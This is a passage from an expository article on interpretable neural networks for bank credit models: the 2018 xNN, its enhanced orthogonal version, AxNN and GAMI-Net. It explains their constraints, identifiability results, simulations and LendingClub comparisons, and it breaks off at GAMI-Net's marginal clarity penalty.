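# Agus Sudjianto's explainable neural networks: xNN and GAMI-Net

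## Background and the first explainable neural network (2018)

An explainable neural network, or xNN, is a neural network with sparse connections, arranged so that a person can plot every part of the calculation and read the plots. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues introduced the design in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (2018), when all five authors worked in Corporate Model Risk at the US bank Wells Fargo. Agus Sudjianto, the second author, later worked on two successors to the design with statisticians at the University of Hong Kong.

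Vaughan and colleagues started from a practical problem. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often predict better than traditional statistical models, particularly on big datasets, but nobody can write down what they compute in a form that a person could check. According to Vaughan and colleagues, regulators require a bank model's input-output relationships to agree with business knowledge, and require the model to include the key economic variables for stress testing, in which a bank projects its losses through a hypothetical downturn. If a model of loan losses predicted fewer defaults as unemployment rose, somebody at the bank would have to notice, but an ordinary neural network has no obvious place to check for that error.

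The supervisory text of the time was less specific than that. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under it, a bank was to check that a model was conceptually sound, and to change its inputs slightly and see whether the output changed by a plausible amount. The agencies suggested changing several inputs at once, because that can expose unexpected interactions. They replaced this text in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "interpretability measures" among the practical ways to assess soundness, and states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance.

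In an ordinary feedforward network, each node takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to that sum. After two or three layers, the inputs are so thoroughly mixed that no single weight means anything on its own. One response, post-hoc explanation, is to leave the network as it is and examine it afterwards from outside, for instance by plotting how its predictions change as one input varies. The other is to restrict the model in advance so that its parts are readable. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto call this intrinsic interpretability in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (2019). Vaughan and colleagues remark that a linear model is very easy to explain but likely to be a poor approximation to anything complicated. The xNN is an attempt at intrinsic interpretability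 that does not give up too much accuracy.

### Additive models and projections

Statisticians had been working on that compromise for decades. In a linear model each input contributes a straight line, and the prediction is the sum of the lines. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, let each input contribute a curve instead, with the shape of the curve estimated from the data:

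g(E[y]) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

Here g is a link function, which puts the outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, g is usually the log-odds, so the curves add up to the log-odds of default. A generalized additive model (GAM) with ten inputs can be shown as ten plots, each containing everything the model does with one input. However, each input must have the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so a GAM cannot represent even the product x₁x₂.

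The additive index model gets round this by mixing the inputs before it bends them:

f(x) = g₁(β₁ᵀx) + g₂(β₂ᵀx) + … + g_K(β_Kᵀx)

Each βₖ, called a projection index, is a list of weights, one per input, and βₖᵀx is the weighted sum βₖ₁x₁ + βₖ₂x₂ + … + βₖₚxₚ, a single number. Applying the one-variable function gₖ to this number gives a ridge function, because the resulting surface varies in only one direction.

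The idea goes back to Friedman and Stuetzle's *Projection Pursuit Regression* (1981). Their procedure builds the sum one term at a time. It searches for the weighted combination of inputs whose smoothed curve explains the most remaining variation, subtracts that curve, and repeats until the next term would explain too little. One of their examples, using 213 observations of air pollution at San Jose, shows what a readable projection looks like. The first combination was roughly temperature minus wind speed, both standardized. Pollution was about constant at low values of this quantity and rose linearly at high values, which correspond to hot, still days.

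Not every projection is easy to interpret. Vaughan and colleagues cite a 1984 proof by Diaconis and Shahshahani that an additive index model can approximate any function as closely as one likes, given enough ridge functions. But a person cannot take in a sum of thirty curves, each over a different mixture of the inputs. Friedman and Stuetzle observed that restricting the search to single inputs often gives a more interpretable model, and Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) dropped the projections altogether in *GAMI-Net*.

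The additive index model is also closely related to the neural network. Yang and colleagues point out that if every ridge function is fixed in advance as the same activation function, the model becomes an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Hwang, Li and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Projection Pursuit and Neural Network Regression Modeling*, had treated projection pursuit and neural networks as two ways of training a feedforward network. In 2018, Vaughan and colleagues took the short step of keeping the form of the additive index model and using a small neural network to represent each ridge function.

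### How the xNN is wired

The function that an xNN computes is

f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁ᵀx) + γ₂h₂(β₂ᵀx) + … + γ_K h_K(β_Kᵀx)

(The printed equation repeats β₁ in the second term, an evident slip.) Data pass through it in three stages.

The inputs first enter the projection layer, which has K nodes, one for each ridge function. Every node receives every input and has a linear activation function, so its output is the weighted sum βₖᵀx.

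Each of these K numbers then goes into its own subnetwork, a small neural network with one input and one output that learns the curve hₖ. No connections run between subnetworks, and this restriction makes the model readable. The connections inside a subnetwork can be as complex as in any other network. Vaughan and colleagues found two hidden layers of 25 and 10 nodes, or even 12 and 6, flexible enough, and report that the choice had little effect on accuracy or explainability. A subnetwork with layers of 12 and 6 nodes has 109 weights and biases, but nobody needs to inspect them, because a graph can show a function of one variable in full.

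Finally, a single node, the combination layer, multiplies each curve by its weight γₖ and adds the results to the constant μ. One could apply a link function to this sum, as in a GAM, but the 2018 paper does not explore this.

Gradient descent on small batches of data trains all of these parts together, as it does in other neural networks. Older methods for additive index models alternate between the curves and the projection indices, holding one fixed while adjusting the other. Yang and colleagues describe this as extremely slow on large datasets and not certain to reach the best solution. Gradient descent is not certain to reach it either, but it can handle data too large to fit in memory. The exact partial derivatives of a trained xNN are also easy to compute, and they show how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

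Nothing so far stops the network from using every input in every projection. For that, Vaughan and colleagues add two ℓ1 penalties to the training objective. An ℓ1 penalty is a charge proportional to the sum of the absolute values of some set of weights. It is the device behind the lasso, a form of linear regression that caps this sum and so, as Tibshirani (2019) summarises it, selects variables automatically. The reason it selects, and does not merely shrink, is that the charge per unit of weight stays the same however small the weight gets. A weight that earns less than its charge in accuracy goes all the way to zero. (With a penalty on squared weights the pressure fades near zero, and small weights survive.)

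The penalty on the β's removes inputs from projections, so that each curve depends on only a few variables. The penalty on the γ's removes whole subnetworks, so the analyst can start with more than the problem needs and let training remove the rest. The γ's are in the model largely for this purpose. They are otherwise redundant, since doubling γₖ and halving hₖ leaves the predictions unchanged, and the authors acknowledge that the data cannot determine them uniquely. *Interpretable Projection Pursuit*, a 1989 Stanford thesis, had already modified projection pursuit to give up some accuracy for simpler projections. The analyst has to set this trade-off by tuning the strength of the penalties.

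### Reading a trained network

Vaughan and colleagues interpret a trained xNN using two sets of plots. The first has one row per subnetwork, with the curve γₖhₖ on the left and a bar on the right for each input's weight in the projection that feeds the subnetwork. The curves and bars together show the entire model except the constant.

The second set has one row per input and shows what the authors call conditional effects. For input j, a dotted line shows γₖhₖ(βₖⱼxⱼ) for each subnetwork, and a solid line shows their sum. This amounts to varying one input while holding the others at zero, which is their average if the data are standardized.

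Their first demonstration uses five inputs drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The outcome is the sum of a straight line in x₁, a quadratic in x₂ and a cubic in x₃ (the first three Legendre polynomials, chosen because they have distinct shapes and a similar scale). The inputs x₄ and x₅ have no effect on the outcome. They fitted an xNN with five subnetworks, tuning only the strength of the penalties, and it recovered this structure. Three subnetworks fitted the line, the quadratic and the cubic, each with weight only on the corresponding input. The penalty switched off the other two subnetworks, and x₄ and x₅ had zero weight in all five.

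The result is clean, but the problem is easy because the true function is already a GAM, and a GAM would have fitted it without any projections. The example shows that the xNN learned to keep the inputs separate even though it could have mixed them.

### A product as two squares

The next simulation is harder, because it contains an interaction:

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² + noise

with a sixth input that has no effect. The term x₃x₄ does not look like a sum of one-variable functions. But any product is a difference of two squares:

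xy = c(ax + by)² − c(ax − by)², where c = 1/(4ab)

This holds for any nonzero a and b, which are usually scaled so that a² + b² = 1. For example, if x = 0.6, y = 0.5 and a = b = 1/√2, then c = 1/2. Here ax + by is 1.1/√2, whose square is 0.605, and ax − by is 0.1/√2, whose square is 0.005. Half the difference is 0.5 × (0.605 − 0.005) = 0.30, which equals 0.6 × 0.5. Each square is a ridge function, so two subnetworks can represent the product exactly.

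Vaughan and colleagues gave the network 20 subnetworks, and five remained active. One was a straight line, mostly in x₁. The other four were quadratics. Two of these were for x₂ and x₅, and the other two combined x₃ and x₄, one with equal weights and one with opposite signs, as in the identity. The mean squared error on held-out data was 0.0028, compared with a noise variance of 0.0025, which is the lowest expected error for any model.

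Friedman and Stuetzle had already done much the same thing. They used the product of two inputs to show why projections help. From 200 noisy observations, their procedure found the directions (0.71, 0.70) and (0.72, −0.69), each with a quadratic curve, and rejected a third as not worth adding. The 2018 result shows that gradient descent on a restricted network can find the same structure when there are more inputs, some of them irrelevant.

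Calling this recovery is questionable, however, because infinitely many pairs of squares give the same product. For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, c is 1/1.92, the squares are 0.5776 and 0.0016, and the answer is again 0.30. Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, proved more generally that several quadratic ridge functions in an additive index model cannot be identified from the data. The data therefore determine the product, but which two parabolas appear depends on something else, perhaps the penalties or the random starting weights. A reader who does not know the identity would also have some trouble seeing "x₃ times x₄" in them.

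The conditional-effect plots for this model are necessarily flat for both x₃ and x₄. If x₄ is held at zero, the product is zero whatever the value of x₃, and the two subnetworks contribute parabolas of opposite sign that cancel. Vaughan and colleagues note that the flat lines should be expected. But both variables matter. With x₄ at 1, moving x₃ from −1 to 1 raises the outcome by 1, as much as x₁ ever does. A reviewer who looked only at the solid lines would conclude that x₃ and x₄ could be dropped. The dotted lines and the projection weights reveal the interaction, but the reviewer has to know to look at them. The 2011 guidance's advice to vary several inputs together is useful in cases like this.

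### Recovering the mechanism, or explaining the model

The xNN cannot exactly represent the function in the last simulation. The outcome is exp(x₁)·sin(x₂) plus noise, and two further inputs have no effect. No finite sum of smooth ridge functions equals this surface. A ridge function is constant in some direction, so its derivative in that direction is zero, and taking K such derivatives, one for each ridge function, reduces a sum of K of them to zero everywhere. The derivative of exp(x₁)·sin(x₂) in any direction is the same surface, rescaled and shifted, so repeated derivatives never reduce it to zero everywhere.

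The network did well anyway. Starting from ten subnetworks, it reached a held-out error of 0.0122 against a floor of 0.01. The true surface has a variance of about 0.49, so the excess error is less than half a percent of what there was to explain. The fitted model is

f₂(−0.43x₁ + 0.33x₂) + f₅(0.46x₁ + 0.34x₂)

where f₂ and f₅ are two curves that anyone can inspect. A third subnetwork kept a small weight on one of the irrelevant inputs, but its curve was constant at zero, so the weight had no effect. The authors put this down to slightly weak penalties. It also means that the bars alone can mislead, and one has to read them together with the curve.

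It is hard to tell from f₂ and f₅ that the data came from an exponential times a sine. Vaughan and colleagues accept this and distinguish *model recoverability* from *explainability*. They define model recoverability as the ability to recover the process that generated the data, and explainability as the ability to describe how the network arrives at its approximation, whether or not the data were generated that way. In their view, the model with the product has both, while the exponential-sine model has only explainability. They add that in practice the user will never know whether a given xNN has recovered the true process.

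An xNN may not recover the process that generated its data, which matters when a bank uses one to predict losses. Its plots describe the model exactly, which is more than most post-hoc methods can offer, so a bank can check that predicted losses rise with unemployment. But if the curve has an odd bend, the plots cannot show whether borrowers behave oddly or whether two ridge functions are approximating a surface they do not fit. Sudjianto and his coauthors suggest that recovery may not even be desirable when the true process is very complex, since an additive approximation will be easier to understand. This is reasonable if the approximation is close, which can be measured on held-out data, but the plots still describe the model rather than the borrowers.

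Vaughan and colleagues also propose using an xNN as a surrogate model, meaning a readable model trained to imitate an unreadable one. The analyst takes a fitted ensemble of trees or an ordinary neural network, records its predictions, trains an xNN on those predictions instead of the real outcomes, and then uses the xNN's plots to explain the original model. Vaughan and colleagues compare this to computer experiments, where engineers fit a simple statistical model to the output of a complicated physical simulation. Engineers can choose the simulation's inputs, however, whereas a bank often has only the data it has observed. Where the xNN's predictions differ from the original model's, its plots do not accurately explain the original. In the 2018 paper, Vaughan and colleagues report no test of how large these differences tend to be, and they leave the loss of accuracy in surrogate use to future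 work.

The 2018 paper tests the xNN only on simulated data with at most six inputs, each drawn independently of the others, whereas the variables in a real loan book tend to move together. The paper describes its examples as simple and says that more complex ones need research. The xNN's errors of 0.0028 and 0.0122 were close to the best possible on these problems, but the paper does not test a gradient boosting machine or an unrestricted neural network on the same data, so it leaves open whether the xNN would match or beat its competitors on harder problems. Within a year, Yang and colleagues, including Sudjianto, were calling the network only partially explainable.

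## Adding sparsity, orthogonality and smoothness (2019–2020)

Plotting every part of an xNN can still reveal little, because many different sets of curves and weights can produce the same predictions. The pairs of parabolas that represent a product are one example. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that an additive index model needs further constraints before it counts as explainable. They posted their preprint in January 2019, revised it that September, and published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2021. Their enhanced xNN keeps the 2018 architecture and restricts the weights and curves. It is also called ExNN, for instance in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021).

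### Three faults in the 2018 version

The redundancy between the scales γₖ and the curves hₖ, which Vaughan and colleagues acknowledged, undermines the penalty meant to remove weak subnetworks. If training divides γₖ by ten and makes hₖ ten times taller, the penalty on that subnetwork falls by 90% but the predictions do not change. A nearly useless subnetwork can therefore remain in the model with little penalty, and the size of γₖ does not show how much the subnetwork matters.

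The projection indices can also be correlated or even identical, so that two subnetworks share what ought to be one curve. Straight lines cause particular trouble. For example,

2x₁ + sin(πx₂) = (2x₁ − x₂) + (sin(πx₂) + x₂)

The left side is a line in x₁ plus a sine curve in x₂. On the right side, the line depends on both inputs and the sine curve is tilted. Both are valid additive index models and make identical predictions, but a reader of the right side would find x₂ in two places, with effects that partly cancel.

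The third fault is that a subnetwork can learn a jagged curve. Smoothing splines, a standard tool for fitting additive models, control the roughness of their curves, but the 2018 network has no such control. Zhang (2020), in *Explainable Neural Networks*, a lecture that covers the enhanced xNN, says the smoothness constraint is meant to prevent "overfitted wiggles".

### The constraints

The enhanced xNN computes the same sum as the 2018 network, with the projection indices now written w₁, …, w_K instead of β₁, …, β_K. To settle the scales, Yang and colleagues require every curve to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 over the data:

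E[hₖ] = 0 and E[hₖ²] = 1

After this normalisation, |γₖ| is the standard deviation of subnetwork k's contribution to the prediction, so a taller curve can no longer compensate for a smaller |γₖ|.

As in 2018, ℓ1 limits on the scales and on the weights in each projection keep the model sparse:

|γ₁| + … + |γ_K| ≤ T₁ and |w₁ₖ| + … + |wₚₖ| ≤ T₂ for each k

The constraint on correlated projections is

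WᵀW = I

where W is the matrix whose columns are the projection indices and I is the identity matrix. This means that every index has length one (its squared weights sum to 1) and that any two indices are at right angles (the products of their corresponding weights sum to 0). The tilted sine curve above is no longer allowed, because the directions (2, −1) and (0, 1) are not at right angles.

Finally, a limit on the squared second derivative keeps each curve smooth:

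∫ [hₖ″(u)]² du ≤ T₃

The second derivative is zero along a straight line and large wherever a curve bends sharply. Yang and colleagues average its square over the data points. Their subnetworks use the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth activation function. With a piecewise-linear one, the second derivative would be zero almost everywhere and the penalty would have no effect.

Because each projection has unit length, the squares of its weights sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to at least 1. The sparsity limit T₂ therefore cannot be lower than 1. The absolute values sum to exactly 1 only when one weight is ±1 and the rest are zero, so at T₂ = 1 each projection contains a single input. No two projections can contain the same input, because they would not be at right angles. The model is then a GAM, and raising T₂ gradually allows projections to mix inputs again.

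### Training with perpendicular projections

During training, the three limits become penalties added to the prediction error, each with an adjustable strength. The normalisation and the orthogonality remain hard constraints. An ordinary gradient step would spoil the right angles between projections, so Yang and colleagues update W with the Cayley transform, following a scheme that Wen and Yin published in 2013:

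W_new = (I + ½τA)⁻¹ (I − ½τA) W, where A = GWᵀ − WGᵀ

Here G is the gradient of the training objective with respect to W, and τ is a step size, fixed at 0.1. The matrix A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so the expression in front of W is a rotation. Rotating perpendicular unit vectors together keeps them perpendicular and of unit length. With two inputs, A has one free number, a, and the update turns both projections through an angle of 2·arctan(τa/2), or about 11 degrees for a = 2. The gradient determines which way they turn, so a small enough step improves the objective.

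For each small batch of data, the algorithm rotates W, updates the other parameters with Adam (a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter), and normalises the curves again. It stops when the validation error no longer improves.

In practice, gradient descent leaves the penalised weights very small but not exactly zero, so a separate pruning step has to finish the job. It uses the importance ratio, which is a subnetwork's share of the total scale:

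|γₖ| / (|γ₁| + … + |γ_K|)

Yang and colleagues rank the subnetworks by this ratio, keep just enough of the top ones for their ratios to total more than 95% or 99%, and delete the rest. They then fix the projections, turn off the sparsity penalties and train the remaining curves a little longer. This extra training is meant to undo the bias from the penalties, which shrink useful scales as well as useless ones.

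### When the curves are unique

A model is identifiable if only one set of component functions yields a given overall function. Yuan's conditions for the identifiability of additive index models in general include linearly independent projection indices and at most one quadratic ridge function. If the projections are orthogonal, more than one ridge function can be quadratic. Yang and colleagues prove that the ridge functions and projections are then identifiable, apart from sign, if at most one ridge function is linear and the quadratic ones all have different coefficients.

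The condition on lines is needed because x₁ + x₂ can be written as two lines, one in each input, or as a single line in the direction (1, 1).

In the proof for the quadratic curves, the sum of squares α₁(w₁ᵀx)² + … + α_m(w_mᵀx)² is written as xᵀUx, where U is a symmetric matrix. If the projections are at right angles, they are eigenvectors of U (directions that U stretches without turning), and each α is the corresponding stretch factor. When the factors all differ, U has only one such set of directions.

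This settles the case of a single product:

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½[(x₁ − x₂)/√2]²

Because the coefficients ½ and −½ differ, no other pair of squares along perpendicular directions gives x₁x₂. The 2018 network could equally well have used the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which are not perpendicular.

With two products the theorem fails. Written the same way, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has four squares with coefficients ½, −½, ½ and −½, which repeat. The same function is also equal to

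½(a² + b² − c² − d²)

where

- a = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2
- b = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2
- c = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2
- d = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

These four projections are also perpendicular, but each contains all four inputs, so a reader wouldn't guess from the plots that x₁ interacts only with x₂. The sparsity penalty ought to help, since the absolute weights in each of these projections sum to 2, versus 1.41 for a projection of two inputs. But that depends on the strength of the penalty and on whether training finds the sparser solution, and the theorem guarantees neither. One of the paper's simulations does contain two products, x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄, but their coefficients happen to differ.

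### What orthogonality gives up

A space of p inputs has at most p mutually perpendicular directions, so the enhanced xNN can have at most p subnetworks. Yang and colleagues suggest p or 10, whichever is smaller. The proof that additive index models can approximate any function no longer applies, because it relies on adding as many ridge functions as necessary.

Orthogonality rules out even some simple functions. By the eigenvector argument, p curves along perpendicular directions can represent any quadratic polynomial exactly, but they cannot represent sin(πx₁) + x₁x₂. The sine curve needs a projection that contains x₁ alone, and the product needs projections that mix x₁ with x₂, which are not perpendicular to the first. A credit model could easily have the same problem if income had a curved effect of its own and also interacted with debt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality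 "might be too restrictive to achieve high prediction accuracy" and propose near-orthogonality for future work.

### Six simulations

To measure the loss in accuracy, they simulated data from six functions of ten inputs, this time with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of inputs. The noise variance was 1, so the lowest achievable expected error was also 1. They drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 observations, held out a fifth of each for validation, and measured the mean squared error on 10,000 further observations. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The ordinary neural network used for comparison had hidden layers of 100 and 60 nodes.

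Scenario 1 is an additive index model with perpendicular projections, exactly as the enhanced xNN assumes. Scenario 2 is additive with projections that are slightly off perpendicular, and scenarios 3 to 6 are not additive. The September 2019 revision gives these errors:

| Scenario | Enhanced xNN, n = 1,000 | 2018 xNN, n = 1,000 | Ordinary network, n = 1,000 | Enhanced xNN, n = 10,000 | 2018 xNN, n = 10,000 | Ordinary network, n = 10,000 |
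|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.086 | 1.088 | 1.232 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.023 |
| 2 | 1.068 | 1.065 | 1.134 | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.011 |
| 3 | 1.100 | 1.099 | 1.115 | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.012 |
| 4 | 1.095 | 1.135 | 1.220 | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 |
| 5 | 1.069 | 1.062 | 1.069 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.011 |
| 6 | 1.105 | 1.083 | 1.083 | 1.027 | 1.003 | 1.012 |

In scenario 1 with 1,000 observations, both versions of the xNN perform far better than the ordinary network and almost equally well. Their advantage comes from their shared additive structure, and the new constraints add little. The gap between the two versions in this scenario was much larger in the January preprint, at 1.100 for the new version and 1.213 for the 2018 version. It largely disappeared in the revision, which used different penalty settings.

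The constraints clearly change the plots. Scenario 1 has four true components, with importance ratios of 41.9%, 28.3%, 19.4% and 10.5%. In the 10,000-observation run that Yang and colleagues plot, the enhanced xNN found all four, with ratios of 41.9%, 28.1%, 19.3% and 10.7%. The 2018 version used five subnetworks and split a single sine curve between two of them. Its accuracy was practically the same as the enhanced version's, so a bank that looked only at test error would not have noticed that the 2018 version's plots were wrong.

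The enhanced xNN did nearly as well in Scenario 2, even though this scenario breaks the orthogonality assumption. Each true projection puts a weight of 0.9 on one input and 0.1 on another. The enhanced xNN instead learned projections with nearly all their weight on one input, with almost no loss of accuracy. This approximation is good and easier to read than the true model, but a reader would miss the small contributions.

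Scenario 6 is less favourable:

y = sin[½π(−x₁ + 2x₃ + x₄)] · exp[½(x₂ + x₃ − x₄)] + noise

The two combinations of inputs are not perpendicular, and the outcome multiplies their curves instead of adding them. With 10,000 observations, the enhanced xNN's error is 1.027, compared with 1.003 for the 2018 version and 1.012 for the ordinary network. Its error was also 1.027 with 5,000 observations, so more data did not help, and the constraints themselves are probably the cause. The enhanced version was less accurate than the 2018 version at every sample size in both scenarios 5 and 6. The loss of accuracy is small in absolute terms (the lasso, a purely linear model, had an error of 1.287 in scenario 6), and some users would accept it for cleaner plots.

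### Loan applications

The paper's only real dataset comes from LendingClub, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders online. It contains about 7.0 million loan applications from January 2015 to June 2018, of which 1.4 million were approved. The task was to predict approval from six variables: application date, amount requested, credit risk score, debt-to-income ratio, length of employment and loan purpose.

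Yang and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen declined one. The ordinary network did best with 98.98%, followed by a random forest with 98.76%, the enhanced xNN with 98.43% and the 2018 version with 98.31%. Logistic regression, the most readable model, came last with 95.53%. The enhanced xNN closed about five sixths of the gap between logistic regression and the ordinary network.

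Its plots show a single curve for each numerical variable. The risk score has an importance ratio of 45.2% and employment length 21.9%. These ratios are shares of summed standard deviations, so they understate the largest component's share of the variance. If the components were uncorrelated, the risk score would account for about 72% of the variance of their sum.

In the model, risk scores around 700 count in an applicant's favour, but the January preprint notes that extremely high scores may count against them. A reviewer would want to ask about that, and would probably not have found it in the weights of an ordinary network. The plot cannot show why it happens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a later version could force a curve to go only up or only down where domain knowledge requires it.

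Because every projection contained essentially one input, the fitted model was approximately a GAM. The paper says the network discovered this structure without prior knowledge, which is fair. But it also means the projections contributed very little on the only real data in the paper. The comparison does not include an ordinary GAM, which might have done as well.

### Main effects first, then projections

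Sudjianto and colleagues at Wells Fargo meanwhile extended the xNN in another way, in *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (Chen, Vaughan and colleagues, 2020). They first fit an ensemble of small GAM networks to capture the main effects, meaning the parts of the prediction that depend on one input alone. They then fit an ensemble of xNNs to the remainder, which they treat as interactions. This avoids the conflict in sin(πx₁) + x₁x₂, since x₁ can have its own curve and also appear in a mixture. They also wanted to save labour, because an xNN needs careful tuning. AxNN therefore builds on AdaNet, a Google tool that grows an ensemble step by step and chooses each new network from several candidates. The resulting model has many ridge functions, so to make it readable they group those that give substantial weight to the same inputs. On four simulated functions without noise, the better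 of their two variants had a lower error than a random forest, the boosted-tree program XGBoost and an ordinary network. XGBoost was slightly ahead on two of three real datasets, with an AUC of 0.852 against 0.847 on a million mortgages. In one simulation AxNN found the strong interactions but missed two weak ones, and in another it merged two overlapping three-way interactions into a single four-way one.

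## GAMI-Net: main effects and pairwise interactions (2020–2021)

Projections had contributed almost nothing to the enhanced xNN's model of the LendingClub data, and the same three authors left them out of their next network. Yang and colleagues released GAMI-Net, named after "generalized additive models with structured interactions", as a preprint in March 2020 and published it in *Pattern Recognition* in December 2021.

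They object to projections because a weighted mixture of inputs, unlike a raw input, usually has no practical meaning that anyone can explain. A bank can discuss whether the odds of approval should rise with income, but it would struggle to discuss whether they should rise with 0.6 times income minus 0.8 times length of employment. Yang and colleagues concede that an additive index model fits mathematically complex functions better, but they consider a GAM simpler and easier to interpret in real applications.

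A GAM has no interactions, so GAMI-Net adds them in pairs:

g(E[y | x]) = μ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum runs over a selected set of variables and the second over a selected set of pairs. Each hⱼ is a main effect, which can be plotted as a curve. Each fⱼₖ is a pairwise interaction, a surface over two variables that can be plotted as a heatmap. Because x₁ has its own curve and the pair (x₁, x₂) has its own surface, GAMI-Net can easily represent sin(πx₁) + x₁x₂, which perpendicular projections cannot. GAMI-Net cannot represent an effect that depends jointly on three or more variables. Yang and colleagues believe that such effects are usually rarer in practice and harder to interpret.

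As in the xNN, a separate subnetwork learns each component, with one input for a main effect and two for an interaction. The default subnetwork has five hidden layers of 40 nodes, or about 6,700 weights and biases. A categorical variable is modeled with just one number per category, and a bar chart shows these numbers. A loan applicant's score is the sum of the values of all the curves and surfaces for that applicant, and each value can be listed. The importance ratio is each component's share of the total variance, whereas the enhanced xNN used the share of the total standard deviation.

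### Two close relatives

Lou, Caruana and colleagues had already proposed this additive form in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013). Microsoft Research distributes a version as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), GAMI-Net's main rival. EBM builds its curves and surfaces by gradient boosting, which adds up many very small decision trees, each fitted to the error that remains. Each tree predicts a constant within each region, so EBM's curves change in steps. Lou and colleagues found their models almost as accurate as the best unrestricted ones on the datasets they tried. They suggest that a model loses little by leaving out high-dimensional functions, because these are hard to estimate from limited data anyway.

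The other related model is the neural additive model, which Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues introduced in *Neural Additive Models*, an April 2020 preprint. It gives each input its own neural network and adds up the outputs, with no interactions. Yang and colleagues call this the same idea as in the xNN. Both models do use separate subnetworks, but an xNN feeds them projections instead of single inputs. Agarwal and colleagues trace a similar design back to 1999, when such networks typically had only one to five hidden units.

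The two groups disagree about jumps in the fitted curves. Yang and colleagues count EBM's sudden steps against it because they are hard to explain. Agarwal and colleagues think an accurate model must be able to represent jumps, since real data contain them. They point to intensive-care records, in which the risk of death changes abruptly at certain levels of bilirubin, and they designed a hidden unit so that their networks could learn such steps. If a lender automatically declines everyone below some credit score, the step is real and a smooth curve will blur it. But a step can also be an accident of how the trees divided a noisy sample, and a reader can't tell which it is from the plot alone.

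### Training in three stages

GAMI-Net first trains all the main-effect subnetworks together by gradient descent, with the interactions held at zero, until the error on a validation set stops improving. The algorithm then shifts each subnetwork's curve to have a mean of zero and ranks the curves from highest to lowest variance. Starting from a model that contains only the constant μ, it adds the curves one at a time in that order and records the validation loss after each addition. It keeps the smallest number of curves that brings the loss within a tolerance, 1% by default, of the lowest recorded loss.

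Suppose there are five variables, and the losses with zero to five curves are

1.00, 0.80, 0.72, 0.703, 0.700, 0.702

The lowest loss is 0.700, with four curves, so any loss up to 0.707 is acceptable. Three curves give 0.703, so the model keeps three. A fourth would lower the loss by 0.4%, which is too little under the rule to justify another plot.

The next stage adds pairwise interactions, but the number of candidates is a problem, since 100 variables form 4,950 pairs. GAMI-Net reduces this number with weak heredity, a rule that allows a pair only if at least one of its variables has kept its main effect. If 6 of the 100 variables keep their main effects, the rule excludes the 4,371 pairs among the other 94 and leaves 579. Strong heredity, which requires both variables to have main effects, would leave only 15.

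Yang and colleagues justify the rule partly by speed and partly by a meta-analysis of published factorial experiments, in which interactions tended to follow it. But the rule can miss an interaction between variables that have no main effects. If the outcome is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, neither variable has any effect on average. The first stage should therefore discard both, so the pair that determines the whole outcome never becomes a candidate.

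GAMI-Net ranks the remaining candidate pairs with FAST, a screening method from Lou and colleagues. FAST works on the residuals, the part of the outcome that the main effects have not explained. For each pair of variables, it cuts each variable's range once, dividing the data into four quadrants, and uses the average residual in each quadrant as the prediction there. It tries every possible pair of cuts and scores the variable pair by the smallest squared error. It keeps tables of running totals so that it doesn't have to go through the data again for each cut.

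These four numbers are a crude model of the residual, but often good enough for ranking pairs. If the residual is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), the best cuts are at ½ and the quadrant averages are 1/16 and −1/16. These averages account for 56% of the residual's variance, so the pair would rank high. A more intricate surface could average to nearly zero in every quadrant and get a low score.

GAMI-Net takes at most 20 of the top pairs by default and trains their subnetworks together while the main effects stay fixed. It then prunes the interactions by the same 1% rule.

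In the last stage, all the remaining subnetworks train together for a while. Yang and colleagues do this because deleting weak components can bias the rest, and because the interactions were trained while the main effects were held fixed.

### Keeping the curves and surfaces apart

A surface over x₁ and x₂ can also represent any curve in x₁ alone. The model can therefore move part of a main effect into an interaction, or back, without changing a single prediction. For two inputs spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, their product can be written as

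x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

One model of this function has no main effects, only the interaction surface x₁x₂ − ¼, so a reader would attribute all of the variance to the interaction. Another has two straight-line main effects, which each account for 43% of the variance, and the small saddle-shaped surface in the last term, which accounts for 14%.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue for the second version in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. They define a pure interaction as the variation that no smaller set of variables can explain, and they show that impure ones can be misleading. When they fitted boosted trees with pairwise interactions to California house prices, the raw heatmap of latitude and longitude put the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. This error disappeared after they moved the main effects out of the heatmap.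 EBM is less prone to the problem because it fits main effects first, but they found that its interactions had still absorbed part of a main effect in a model of intensive-care deaths.

GAMI-Net discourages such mixing with a penalty that Yang and colleagues call marginal clarity:

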